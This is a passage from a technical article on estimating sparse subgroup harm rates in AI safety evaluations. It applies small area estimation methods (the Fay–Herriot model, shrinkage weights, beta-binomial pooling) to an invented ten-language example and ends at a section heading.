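# Partial pooling of sparse subgroup harm rates in AI evaluations: small area estimation and nonparametric random effects

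## Why harm rates for small subgroups are hard to measure

Partial pooling is a statistical method for estimating many related rates at once. Each subgroup's estimate is a compromise between its own data and data from the other subgroups. The method is central to small area estimation, a field that developed because governments wanted figures for counties where a national survey had interviewed only a handful of people. Evaluators of AI systems have a similar shortage of data. They want to know how often a language model gives harmful responses in each language it serves, or to each group of users, but for many of those subgroups they have only a few dozen graded responses.

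The usual reason for reporting results by subgroup is that a single headline score can hide a part of the system that does badly (Kawano, Li and Parker, *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, 2026). Each subgroup is called a slice, or a "domain" in survey statistics. Rao and Rao explain in *Inferential Issues in Model-based Small Area Estimation* (2026) that a domain is called a "small area" when its own sample is too small for a reliable estimate. A language with a hundred million speakers is therefore a small area if the evaluators graded only 25 responses in it.

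Dividing evaluation data into subgroups quickly leaves few prompts in each. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two open-weight models by government AI institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the UK and elsewhere. The tests covered ten languages and five harm categories, or fifty combinations per model. The institutes had to translate more than 6,000 prompts, although the full datasets held only 100 to 251 prompts per category, and the published results rest on a single run per language. Smaller teams have less data. Running one model through HELM, a large benchmark suite, can cost $9,337 in fees alone, according to Kawano and colleagues, and open-ended answers often need a human grader as well.

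Few evaluators report how uncertain the resulting numbers are. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) reports that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers include any statistics, and finds almost no guidance on methods for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. Most slices are that small.

### The harm rate and its direct estimate

A slice's harm rate is the share of responses in its target population that would count as harmful under the grading rule. Someone has to choose that population, which may be a fixed list, such as every conversation a deployed system handled last month, or an open-ended class of similar requests. *New Report*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, makes the same distinction for accuracy. It defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on the questions in the benchmark and "generalized accuracy" as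 performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the benchmark is only a sample of that universe.

Even with the population settled, the harm rate can change while the model stays the same. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the rate also depends on how the testers elicit responses, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol. A comparison between languages therefore needs the same grading standard in each.

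The direct estimate of a harm rate uses the slice's own graded responses and nothing from the outcomes of other slices. With simple random sampling, it is the number of harmful responses divided by the number graded, n. If the true rate is p, and the responses are independent draws from a much larger population, the direct estimate has sampling variance

p(1 − p)/n.

The sampling variance measures how much the estimated harm rate would vary if evaluators repeatedly drew new samples of n responses. Its square root is the standard error, which is in the same units as the rate. Halving the standard error takes four times as many responses.

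Rare harms make the problem worse because the standard error shrinks more slowly than the rate does. With 25 responses and a true rate of 50%, the standard error is 10 percentage points, a fifth of the rate. With the same number of responses and a true rate of 2.4%, it is 3.1 points, which is more than the rate itself.

Sampling variance is one part of an estimate's error. The other is bias, the gap between the estimate's average over repeated samples and the true rate. Under simple random sampling the direct estimate has no bias; it is right on average and often wrong in the particular case. Mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth, combines the two, and Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) use it as the yardstick for subgroup estimates in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*:

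mean squared error = bias² + variance.

An estimator with some bias can therefore be more accurate than an unbiased one if its estimates vary much less. Intervals need a separate test called coverage, which measures how often they contain the true rate over repeated samples. A 95% interval that contains the true rate only 80% of the time is too narrow, even if its midpoint is accurate.

### Ten invented languages

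In this invented example, a model answered prompts in ten languages, and graders marked 30 of its 1,235 responses as harmful, an overall rate of 2.4%. The last column gives the standard error each language's direct estimate would have if its true rate were 2.4%.

| Language | Harmful / graded | Direct estimate | Standard error at a true rate of 2.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8/400 | 2.0% | 0.8 points |
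| B | 6/300 | 2.0% | 0.9 points |
| C | 5/200 | 2.5% | 1.1 points |
| D | 1/100 | 1.0% | 1.5 points |
| E | 1/60 | 1.7% | 2.0 points |
| F | 0/50 | 0.0% | 2.2 points |
| G | 1/40 | 2.5% | 2.4 points |
| H | 0/25 | 0.0% | 3.1 points |
| I | 5/40 | 12.5% | 2.4 points |
| J | 3/20 | 15.0% | 3.4 points |

Languages I and J account for 5% of the responses and 27% of the harms. The two languages may be badly protected, or their high share of harms may be due to chance, and partial pooling has to handle this kind of uncertainty.

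### What zero harmful responses can show

All 25 of Language H's responses were harmless. If its true harm rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^25. Setting this probability to 0.05 gives p = 11.3%, the one-sided 95% upper bound. A true rate of 11% would still produce 25 harmless responses about one time in twenty. At a true rate of 2.4%, this would be the most likely result, with a probability of 54%.

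The shortcut for this calculation, the "rule of three", gives an upper bound of roughly 3/n, which is 12% for H and 6% for F. Drug regulators rely on it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, also applies it to age and gender subgroups, and warns that it can overstate the frequency of unseen side effects. The upper bound is a poor substitute for an estimate because entering 12% for language H in the table would place it beside language I, where the graders found five harmful responses.

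Showing that a harm rate is low takes a lot of data. Kaur calculates that ruling out a harm rate of 1% at the 95% level takes 299 responses with no harmful ones. Ten languages would need 2,990 responses, more than twice the whole invented sample, and if any language had even one harmful response, 299 would no longer be enough for that language.

Kaur also measures how far a clean record should shift belief between two candidate rates. For language H, a record of 25 clean responses is (0.98/0.99)^25 = 0.78 times as probable under a 2% rate as under a 1% rate, so it barely moves the odds. Kaur gets almost the same ratio, 0.77, from 520 clean responses when the candidates are 0.1% and 0.05%, because the lower rates offset the larger sample.

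The interval in most introductory textbooks, the direct estimate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors, also fails when the count is zero. With no harmful responses, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 0%. For a slice of 25 with a true rate of 2.4%, 54% of samples contain no harmful responses, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 46% of the time. Arawjo criticises existing guidance for relying on such normal approximations with small test sets.

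Wilson's method gives better intervals when counts are zero, but they are still wide for small samples. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) gave the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct harmful requests from HarmBench in six languages and had a second model label the responses. No English response was labelled unsafe in either of two subsets, yet the 95% Wilson intervals ran up to 7.1% for the subset of 50 prompts and 13.3% for the subset of 25. (The second figure is higher than the 11.3% above mainly because Wilson's interval is two-sided.) On the subset of 25, the Yoruba rate was 24%, with an interval from 11.5% to 43.4%, based on six responses labelled unsafe that no Yoruba speaker had checked.

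Gaikwad therefore does not rely on any single percentage and instead merges the five non-English languages, with 35 unsafe responses in 375, against 0 in 75 for English. Chance would rarely produce a difference this large (p = 0.0013). The test treats the 375 responses as independent, although they come from the same 75 prompts in five translations, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests. The merged result supports the claim that the model is less safe outside English, but it does not show whether the model is less safe in Yoruba than in Tagalog.

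### Why small slices top and bottom the rankings

Suppose all ten invented languages had a true harm rate of exactly 2.4%. A slice of 20 responses would give an estimate of 0% in 61% of samples and 5% or more in the rest, since a single harmful response already makes 5%. A slice of 400 would give 5% or more in fewer than one in a hundred samples and would almost never give zero. If the languages are ranked by direct estimate, those with few responses will therefore tend to fill the top and the bottom, regardless of how the model behaves.

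*The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) describes cases where people mistook chance variation in small groups for a real effect. The US counties with the lowest kidney-cancer rates are mostly rural and thinly populated, and so are the counties with the highest. Looking only at the lowest rates might suggest that clean air and fresh food prevent the disease. But in a county of 100 people, one death is enough to move the county from the lowest group to the highest.

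School test scores show the same pattern. Donors including the Gates Foundation spent heavily on breaking up large American schools, and supporters pointed to the many small schools among the best performers. Wainer and a colleague checked fifth-grade scores at 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. The 50 smallest schools, about 3% of the total, included six of the 50 best performers, four times the expected number, and nine of the 50 worst. Across all the schools, scores had no apparent relation to size.

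In the invented data, the languages with the two lowest harm rates (F and H) and the two highest (I and J) all have 50 graded responses or fewer. Chance easily explains the low rates but is a weaker explanation for the high ones. If the true rate were 2.4%, five or more harmful responses in 40, as in I, would occur in about one of every 400 samples, and three or more in 20, as in J, in about one of every 80. Given that there are ten languages to look through, J's result is suggestive at most, but I's is hard to attribute to chance. A method that dismissed every extreme rate in a small subgroup as noise would therefore risk missing real differences.

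### Each slice alone, one rate for all, or a compromise

The simplest policy, no pooling, reports each direct estimate unadjusted. Complete pooling, the opposite extreme, gives every slice the overall rate, 2.4% in the example. That estimate is very stable, with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, but it is biased for every language whose true rate differs from it.

Complete pooling can still have a smaller mean squared error than using a slice's own observed rate. If we treat the overall rate as fixed, this happens for language H, with 25 responses, when H's true rate is between about 0.7% and 8%. For language A, with 400 responses, it happens only when A's true rate is between about 1.8% and 3.3%. The better policy therefore differs from slice to slice and depends on the true rates, which nobody knows.

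Partial pooling takes a weighted average of a subgroup's direct estimate and the overall rate. Suppose J's true rate is 10%. The direct estimate then has a root-mean-square error of 6.7 points, all from sampling, while the overall rate has an error of 7.6 points, nearly all from bias. An even mix has half the bias of the overall rate and half the standard error of the direct estimate, so its root-mean-square error is 5.1 points, lower than that of either estimate alone. With J's observed data, the even mix gives 8.7%, but its expected value is about 6%, so on average it understates the harm rate of a dangerous language. An evaluator looking for dangerous languages may care more about that bias than about the squared error.

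The University of Toronto's *Hierarchical (Multilevel) Models* includes a standard teaching example of partial pooling, in which the weight given to each group's own average, relative to the overall average, is estimated from the data. The example uses 919 measurements of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, from 85 Minnesota counties, with between 1 and 116 per county. Lac Qui Parle county has two measurements, which average 2.60 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 1.22 for the state. Partial pooling puts the county at 1.61, because Minnesota counties do not differ enormously and two high readings are weak evidence that this one is exceptional. Anoka county has 52 measurements, so its estimate changes only slightly. The weights depend on how a subgroup's sampling variance compares with the spread of true rates between subgroups.

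Pfeffermann (2013), in *New Important Developments in Small Area Estimation*, explains that the bias of a pooled figure usually can't be assessed accurately enough for a particular area. Choosing the weight for each slice by comparing its variance with that bias therefore rarely works. Assessing the bias would require a good direct estimate for the slice, and if we had one, there would be little reason to pool.

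### From national surveys to county figures

Official statisticians met this difficulty first. *A Bayesian semi-parametric model for small area estimation* (Malec and Müller, 2008) describes how it arose in the US National Health Interview Survey. The survey's designers chose a sample large enough for national estimates and concentrated the interviews in relatively few places to save on travel. Officials who allocate money and run health services also wanted local estimates, at about the same precision. The US National Center for Health Statistics pioneered an early solution, the "synthetic" estimate, which averages the national rates for each demographic group according to the county's demographic make-up. This is complete pooling within each group, and it assumes that people of the same age, sex and race have the same rate wherever they live. Schaible and colleagues tested this assumption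 on outcomes from the US census, where the true local figures were available, and found that it often failed. Statisticians responded by treating each area's departure from its synthetic estimate as a random effect, drawn from a distribution whose spread they could estimate from all the areas' data. This let them estimate the typical size of the bias, though the bias of any one area remained unknown. Robert Fay and Roger Herriot used a model of this kind in 1979 to estimate average incomes in small places in the US.

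## How the Fay–Herriot model combines a slice's data with the rest

Fay and Herriot estimated incomes in places with fewer than 1,000 residents by combining each place's own sample figure with a prediction based on its county's income, tax returns and housing data (Datta and Ghosh, 2012, *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation*). The combined estimates had a smaller average error than either the sample figures or the county averages, according to *Mean Squared Prediction Error Estimators of EBLUP of a Small Area Mean* (2024), and the US Census Bureau adopted the method. The model works the same way when the slices are languages and the figures are harm rates.

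### The two equations

For slice i, the model is

zᵢ = θᵢ + eᵢ, with eᵢ ~ N(0, dᵢ)

θᵢ = xᵢ′β + vᵢ, with vᵢ ~ N(0, σ²)

where N(0, d) means a normal curve with mean 0 and variance d.

The upper equation is the sampling model. The direct estimate zᵢ equals the true harm rate θᵢ plus an error eᵢ with sampling variance dᵢ. The model treats dᵢ as known, although it is rarely known in practice.

The lower equation is the linking model. Its covariates, xᵢ, are known for every slice, such as the average score an automated judge gave to all of the slice's responses. The coefficients β are the same for all slices, so xᵢ′β is the rate predicted for a slice from its covariates alone. The random effect vᵢ is the slice's departure from that prediction, and the between-slice variance σ² measures how large these departures tend to be. Without covariates, the prediction is the same number for every slice,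 the centre.

Both equations use a normal distribution, which harm counts in small slices do not follow closely. Kawano and colleagues point out that this approximation is worst in the smallest slices, whose estimates rely most on the other slices' data.

### Deriving the shrinkage weight

Suppose for now that we know β and σ², and write μ for the slice's predicted rate. A partially pooled estimate gives weight w to the direct estimate and 1 − w to the prediction:

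wz + (1 − w)μ.

Its error is we − (1 − w)v. The two parts are independent and average zero, so the mean squared error is

w²d + (1 − w)²σ².

The left-hand term comes from noise in the slice's own data, and the right-hand term from treating the slice as more typical than it is. Raising w increases one and reduces the other. Setting the derivative to zero gives wd = (1 − w)σ², and so

w = σ²/(σ² + d).

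This is the shrinkage weight. It gives a mean squared error of wd, which is less than both the error of the direct estimate (d) and that of the prediction (σ²).

The derivation used only means and variances, and Datta and Ghosh prove that the result is the best linear unbiased predictor whatever the shape of the two distributions. If both are normal, no other unbiased predictor, linear or nonlinear, does better, but a nonlinear rule may do better if the random effects are not normal.

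*The Geometry of Informativeness* (Lee, 2026) shows that the weight w is also a reliability coefficient of the kind psychologists compute for tests. It is the share of the variance between direct estimates that is due to real differences between slices rather than sampling noise. When σ² and d are equal, w is one half.

As d grows, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate moves towards the prediction. A slice with no graded responses has a weight of zero and receives the prediction, as *Estimating the prevalence of anemia rates among children under five* (2022) notes for Peruvian districts. As d shrinks, the weight approaches one. Kawano and colleagues conclude from this that, with enough graded responses, the estimate converges on the true rate even if the linking model is wrong, but 25 responses are not enough.

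### The ten languages under the model

This example applies the model to the ten invented languages with a centre of 3% and a between-slice variance of 0.002 (a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points). The centre is a round figure between the overall rate of 2.4%, which languages A and B dominate, and the plain average of the ten direct estimates, 3.9%. In the table, d is calculated from the overall rate as 0.024 × 0.976 divided by the number of graded responses.

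| Language | Graded | Direct estimate | d | Weight | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 2.0% | 0.00006 | 0.97 | 2.0% |
| B | 300 | 2.0% | 0.00008 | 0.96 | 2.0% |
| C | 200 | 2.5% | 0.00012 | 0.94 | 2.5% |
| D | 100 | 1.0% | 0.00024 | 0.89 | 1.2% |
| E | 60 | 1.7% | 0.00040 | 0.84 | 1.9% |
| F | 50 | 0.0% | 0.00047 | 0.81 | 0.6% |
| G | 40 | 2.5% | 0.00059 | 0.77 | 2.6% |
| H | 25 | 0.0% | 0.00095 | 0.68 | 1.0% |
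| I | 40 | 12.5% | 0.00059 | 0.77 | 10.3% |
| J | 20 | 15.0% | 0.00119 | 0.63 | 10.5% |

Language A's estimate barely changes. J's drops from 15% to 10.5%, and H's rises from 0% to 1.0%, which is more believable for a language with 25 clean responses. I and J are still far above the rest, but the gap between them has almost closed because J's sample is half the size of I's, so the model shrinks J's estimate more.

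If the model and its inputs are right, pooling reduces the mean squared error by about a quarter on average across the ten languages. The reduction is largest for language J, at 37%, and is 3% for language A.

These are averages over all the true rates a slice might have had. For any particular true rate, the pooled estimate is still biased. If J's true rate is 10%, its pooled estimate will average 7.4% over repeated samples. The formulas above imply that pooling lowers a slice's own expected squared error only if its true rate is within √(2σ² + d) of the prediction, which is about 7 percentage points when d = 0.001.

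In 1961 James and Stein proved that, with three or more unknown means and equal, known sampling variances, a shrinkage estimator has a lower total squared error than the direct estimates, whatever the true means are. Hirose and Lahiri (2017), in *A New Model Variance Estimator for an Area Level Small Area Model*, stress that this guarantee does not extend to each mean. Shrinkage may therefore still give a worse estimate than the direct one for a language with an unusually high harm rate.

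A related weakness is that the weight depends on d and σ² but not on the slice's own result. Languages G and I both have 40 graded responses, so both have a weight of 0.77, although G's direct estimate is close to the centre and I's is far from it. Sugasawa, Kubokawa and Ogasawara (2015), in *Empirical Uncertain Bayes Methods in Area-level Models*, develop a variant, first proposed by Datta and Mandal, in which a slice may have no random effect. This variant multiplies the weight by the probability, given the data, that the slice really departs from its prediction. If the prior probability of a random effect is one half and the other inputs are unchanged, G's weight falls to 0.25 while I's stays at 0.77.

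### Estimating how much the slices differ

In practice, evaluators have to estimate σ² from the same direct estimates. The simplest way is to match moments. The squared distance between a direct estimate and its prediction has an expected value of σ² + d, where d is the sampling variance, so subtracting the average d from the average squared distance gives an estimate of σ². In the example, the average squared distance from the 3% centre is 0.0026 and the average d is 0.0005, so the estimate is about 0.0021.

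Fay and Herriot refined this by giving noisier slices less influence. With m slices and p coefficients, they looked for the σ² that solves

Σ (zᵢ − xᵢ′β)²/(σ² + dᵢ) = m − p,

re-estimating β at each trial value. For the ten languages the solution is about 0.0020, with an estimated centre of 3.6%. Using that centre instead of 3% would raise the estimates for H and J by only 0.2 points.

The equation's left side falls as σ² rises, so if it is already below m − p when σ² is zero, the equation has no positive solution. This happens when the direct estimates are closer together than we would expect from sampling noise alone. Statisticians then set σ² to zero, which makes every weight zero, and the method pools completely.

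Without languages I and J, the other eight in the example have a combined harm rate of 1.9%. Their average squared distance from that rate is 0.0001, which is less than their average d of 0.0004, so the moment estimate would be negative and σ² is set to zero. All eight languages then receive an estimate of 1.9%, even A with its 400 responses. The evidence that the ten languages differ at all therefore comes from I and J, which have 60 responses between them.

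Maximum likelihood chooses the σ² under which the observed data would be most probable. A common version, REML, corrects for β being estimated too. Both can still estimate σ² as zero. Hirose and Lahiri applied REML to child poverty rates in the 50 US states and Washington, DC. For 1992 the estimate of σ² was zero, so the model gave no weight even to California's direct estimate, the most precise in the country. For 1993 the estimate was positive and California's weight was 0.44, though poverty in California is unlikely to have become so much more distinctive in a year.

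An estimate of zero is therefore weak evidence that slices are alike, especially when there are few of them. Hirose and Lahiri also simulated 15 areas whose true σ² was 15.94, about as large as the typical sampling variance, and REML still estimated σ² as zero in 12.4% of the samples. They avoid this by multiplying the likelihood by a factor that equals zero when σ² is zero, so the maximum is always at a positive value. Their method gave California a weight of 0.28 in 1992. In the simulation it improved the estimated weights, but the final estimates were hardly more accurate than with REML.

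Even a positive estimate of σ² can be far off. For the ten languages, the usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of 0.0011, more than half the estimate, and ten languages is a small sample for that formula. The estimate also depends on the method. Weighting each language in proportion to its number of graded responses, as in a common method for combining medical trials, lowers the moment estimate from about 0.002 to 0.0006 and J's pooled estimate from 10.5% to 7.0%.

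Having few slices also biases the weights. The weight is a curved function of σ², so an unbiased estimate of σ² does not give an unbiased weight. For slices with equal sampling variances, Hirose and Lahiri show that, before any cut-off at zero, the average pull towards the prediction is too strong by a fraction of exactly 2/(m − p − 2). This is 29% with ten slices and no covariates, and 2% with 100 slices.

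A full Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution for σ², updates it with the data, and averages the pooled estimates over all the values that remain plausible. Kawano and colleagues fit their basic model this way, with a flat prior that weights all values equally. Because the analysis never puts all its probability on σ² = 0, it never pools completely.

The prior matters when there are few slices. Datta and Ghosh estimated median family income in 15 southeastern US states. A moment method put σ² at 192,527 (in squared dollars), while the Bayesian average under a flat prior was 2,063,419 because very large values of σ² remained plausible. For a state with an average sampling variance, the moment estimate gives the state's own estimate a weight of 0.08, which is nearly complete pooling, while the Bayesian figure gives it a weight of 0.49. Fifteen states were too few to determine which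 weight was better.

### How uncertain the pooled estimates are

The mean squared error of wd assumed that β and σ² were known. Datta and Ghosh set out the usual approximation for when they are not:

mean squared error ≈ g₁ + g₂ + g₃.

Here g₁ is wd as before, g₂ is the error from estimating β, and g₃ is the error from estimating σ². g₃ equals d²/(σ² + d)³ times the variance of the estimate of σ², so it shrinks as the number of slices grows.

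For language J, the three terms are 0.00074, 0.00003 and 0.00005. Their sum corresponds to a typical error of 2.9 points, compared with 2.7 if we knew the centre and σ², and 3.4 for the direct estimate. Uncertainty about σ² reduces the gain from pooling, but most of the gain remains.

The naive error estimate is g₁ + g₂, calculated with the estimated σ². It is too low because it leaves out g₃, and because g₁ calculated from an estimated σ² is also too low on average, by roughly another g₃. Standard corrections therefore add g₃ twice. In Hirose and Lahiri's simulation with 15 areas, the naive estimate was between 10% and 18% too low for the three areas they report in detail.

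In the income data, the pooled figure's estimated error after the correction was higher than the direct estimate's for North Carolina and Florida, two states with relatively precise direct estimates. For the other 13 states it was lower, by up to 80%.

An estimate of zero for σ² also causes trouble here, because it makes g₁ zero, and the formula then treats every slice as if it matched its prediction exactly. Datta and Ghosh therefore prefer the Bayesian posterior variance, which averages g₁ over plausible values of σ² and automatically accounts for the other two sources of error. It can still be wrong if the normal linking model is wrong, because all three terms depend on that model.

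### Modelling individual responses instead

The Fay–Herriot model is an "area-level" model, meaning that it sees only one direct estimate and one sampling variance per slice. Battese, Harter and Fuller (1988), in *An error-components model for prediction of county crop areas*, introduced the main alternative, which they used to combine survey and satellite data. Their "unit-level" model describes each observation j in slice i:

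yᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ′β + vᵢ + eᵢⱼ.

The covariates now describe individual observations, and in an AI evaluation they could include the topic or length of each prompt. This helps if one language happened to receive harder prompts than another. The random effect vᵢ still applies to the whole slice. If individual errors have variance s², the shrinkage weight for a slice with n observations is σ²/(σ² + s²/n). This is the earlier formula with s²/n in place of d, but evaluators can now estimate s² by pooling the within-slice variation from all slices.

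A linear model of this kind fits poorly when each outcome is either harmful or harmless. Gao and Wakefield (2022), in *Smoothed Model-Assisted Small Area Estimation*, give the usual replacement, which assigns each response its own probability of harm and models the log odds. They also explain that unit-level models can lose the correction for unequal sampling. Suppose evaluators deliberately grade a larger share of the conversations that users have flagged than of the rest. A direct estimate can correct for this by giving each flagged conversation less weight, and a Fay–Herriot model built on that estimate keeps the correction. A unit-level model that ignores the weights may stay biased however many responses the evaluators grade.

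AI evaluators usually have every individual grade, so they can use either model. The unit-level model makes fuller use of the data when prompts differ in ways that matter and the sampling was simple. The area-level model is easier to combine with a complicated sampling scheme, and it works even with only a published table of rates and standard errors.

### When the sampling variances are unknown

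Treating d as known is convenient because the model can't separate it from σ² without outside information. Datta and Ghosh note that with only one direct estimate per slice, the spread of the estimates shows only the sum of the two variances. But the model still needs a value for d, and the obvious source is a poor one for small slices.

Estimating the sampling variance d from the slice's own harm rate would make the model discount J's alarming result heavily and treat H's clean record as free of error. J had 3 harmful responses in 20, which gives d = 0.15 × 0.85/20 = 0.0064, a weight of 0.24 and a pooled estimate of 5.9%. H had none in 25, which gives d = 0, a weight of one and a pooled estimate of 0%.

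Using the overall rate for every language, as in the table, avoids this but understates the sampling variance wherever the true rate is high. If J's true rate is 10%, its sampling variance is 0.0045, nearly four times the figure in the table. The weight should then be 0.31, which would put J at 6.7%. The choice of d alone can therefore move J's estimate between 5.9% and 10.5%, as much as any uncertainty about σ² does.

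Survey statisticians face the same difficulty. Wakefield, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *Automatic Variance Adjustment for Small Area Estimation*, studied acute undernutrition among young children in Zambia, which affects about 4% of them. In 24 of 115 districts, the survey data did not allow a variance estimate. They add "phantom" data, an imaginary earlier sample with a chosen rate and size, which moves estimates away from exactly zero and gives every district a usable variance. *Toward a Principled Workflow for Prevalence Mapping Using Household Survey Data* (2025) describes a similar fix for 12 of 300 areas, using phantom data with the same rate as the surrounding region. The method is quick and automatic, but someone has to choose how much phantom data to add.

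An older approach, the generalized variance function, fits a curve across all slices that relates the variances to the estimated rates, and sometimes to covariates. Each slice's d is then read from the curve. The overall-rate formula in the table is a crude version of this in which only sample size varies.

Other methods model the rates and the variances together, so that estimates of both use information from other slices. More slices do not by themselves improve each slice's own variance estimate, as *Small Area Predictors with Dual Shrinkage of Means and Variances* (2015) points out, so the variance estimates have to share information too. *Bayesian Estimators for Small Area Models Shrinking Both Means and Variances* (Sugasawa, Tamae and Kubokawa, 2015) compares three versions. The version by You and Chapman treats each variance estimate as noisy data but gives every true variance its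 own nearly flat prior, so the variance estimates share no information. Maiti, Ren and Sinha modeled the true variances as draws from a common distribution, but Sugasawa and his co-authors found the estimates of that distribution unstable.

Their version is fully Bayesian. It estimates each slice's variance as a weighted average of the slice's own variance estimate and a common value, adjusted for sample size. With the settings they recommend, the slice's own estimate has a weight of n/(n + 2), which is 0.78 for a slice with 7 observations and 0.91 for one with 20. The common value steadies the estimates for the very smallest slices and has little influence on the rest.

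These joint models suit measurements such as income or crop area, where the spread of the observations is separate evidence about the sampling variance. Harm grades offer no such evidence, because once we know that 3 of J's 20 responses were harmful, we also know the spread of the 20 grades. For language H, the spread is zero, and with 25 responses the joint model would still give that zero a weight of 0.93. With yes-or-no grades, the sampling variance depends on the true harm rate, so we have to estimate the two together from the counts.

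## Pooling rare harms when most counts are zero or one

Six of the ten invented languages have three or fewer harmful responses, and the normal model performs worst on counts this small. To address this, survey statisticians either keep the normal model and stabilize its sampling variances, or replace the normal distribution for the data with a model of the counts themselves.

### Where the normal approximation fails

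As the previous section showed for H, the variance estimated from a slice with no harmful responses is zero, so pooling leaves its rate at 0%. The same problem affects slices with a few harmful responses, because the estimated variance rises with the estimated rate. Languages G and I both have 40 graded responses, but the formula gives G a variance of 0.0006 and I a variance of 0.0027. With a between-slice variance of 0.002, the weights on their own rates are 0.77 and 0.42. Pooling therefore keeps more of a rate that is low by chance than of one that is high by chance, so the pooled estimates are too low on average.

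Normal intervals also include impossible values. In any slice with 14 or more graded responses, a count of one, two or three gives a 95% interval that extends below zero. Even after pooling with the previous section's model, the intervals for languages D to H all start below zero, and H's runs from about −4% to 6%.

Published safety results contain both faults. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited open-weight models for harmful compliance, meaning unsafe answers to toxic prompts. On the XSTest benchmark, they report a rate of 0.00% ± 0.00 for eleven models and 0.44% ± 0.92 for three others, an interval that starts at −0.48%.

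In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how badly normal intervals, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, perform on small ones. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 evaluations for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed data, also fell short. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian intervals stayed close to their nominal coverage at every size.

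These simulations mostly used rates too high to represent rare harms. Only one in twenty of their true rates would fall below 5%, and the extra runs with other rates went no lower than the equivalent of a fixed 5% harm rate or a spread of rates around 17%. For a true rate of 2.4%, the textbook interval's coverage is 46% with 25 responses, 70% with 50 and 91% with 100.

### Smoothing the variances

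The smallest fix is to keep the Fay–Herriot model and change only d. According to *Impact of Frequentist and Bayesian Methods on Survey Sampling Practice* (2011), the usual practice is to smooth the estimated variances and then treat the smoothed values as true. The overall-rate formula used earlier is the simplest case of this smoothing, but it understates the variance for a language with a high harm rate.

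You and Rao proposed in 2002 that the sampling variance should depend on the area's true rate. A crude way to do this is to put a pooled estimate into p(1 − p)/n, recalculate the weight and the estimate, and repeat until the estimate settles. With the centre at 3% and σ² at 0.002, J settles at 7.4%. For H the original fault returns. The successive estimates are 1.0%, 0.5% and 0.3%, and they continue down to zero because each lower estimate gives a smaller variance and so a larger weight. A full Bayesian analysis would average over the possible rates instead of plugging one in, but it would still use a normal curve for a count that cannot be negative.

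Another option is to convert the direct estimates to the log-odds scale, log(p/(1 − p)), before fitting the model. *Toward a Principled Workflow for Prevalence Mapping Using Household Survey Data* does this by default. Under simple random sampling, the variance on this scale is about 1/(np(1 − p)), which reverses the earlier pattern. G has a variance of 1.03 and I has 0.23, so the model gives the low rate less weight than the high one. This weighting is more sensible because one harmful response provides little evidence about a ratio. But an observed rate of zero has no finite log odds, so F and H need some adjustment, such as phantom data, before they can enter the model.

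### The beta-binomial model

A count needs no separate variance estimate if the model describes how the count arises. Suppose a slice's true harm rate is p and its n responses are independent. The probability of y harmful responses is then proportional to

pʸ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʸ.

For the linking model, the beta distribution is a convenient choice because it covers only rates between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to

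pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹.

Multiplying the two expressions adds the exponents, so the posterior distribution of p is also a beta distribution, with a + y in place of a and b + n − y in place of b. The mean of a beta distribution is its first number divided by the sum of both, which gives the pooled estimate:

(y + a)/(n + a + b).

The prior therefore acts like an earlier sample of a + b responses, a of them harmful. The total, a + b, is the prior strength, written M here, and the prior mean is μ = a/M. With these symbols the estimate becomes

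[n/(n + M)] × (y/n) + [M/(n + M)] × μ,

which is again a weighted average of the direct estimate and the centre. The weight n/(n + M) never depends on y, so a zero count causes no trouble.

The prior variance of the slice rates is μ(1 − μ)/(M + 1). With a mean of 3%, a strength of 14 gives a variance of 0.0019, close to the 0.002 used before. Then a is 0.42 and b is 13.58. The estimated rate becomes 3.42/34 = 10.1% for language J, 0.42/39 = 1.1% for H, 0.42/64 = 0.7% for F and 8.42/414 = 2.0% for A.

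These estimates are nearly the same as those from the normal model with smoothed variances, because the weight n/(n + M) equals the Fay–Herriot weight when d is the sampling variance averaged over the prior distribution of rates. The larger gain is in the intervals, which now stay between 0 and 1. J's 95% interval runs from roughly 2.5% to 22%. H's one-sided upper bound is about 4.4%, compared with 11.3% from its 25 responses alone, and the difference comes entirely from the prior. The intervals for J and H are both somewhat too narrow because they treat μ and M as known.

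A beta prior produces pooling only if μ and M reflect the other slices, but many AI evaluations use a fixed beta prior. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) forecasts how often OpenAI's models would misbehave after release, and smooths every count by adding half a harmful response and half a harmless one. With about 1.3 million conversations, the choice of prior has little effect on most rates. In a slice of 20, however, the implied prior mean of 50% would raise J from 15% to 16.7%, away from the other languages. The uniform prior that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for a single score adds one harmful and one harmless response, which would put J at 18.2%.

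In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) likewise give each prompt an independent beta prior. When they estimate how often a model refuses each of 100 harmful prompts, the results for one prompt don't affect the estimates for the other 99. They assume independence for simplicity and leave relaxing that assumption to future work.

### How much the prior strength matters

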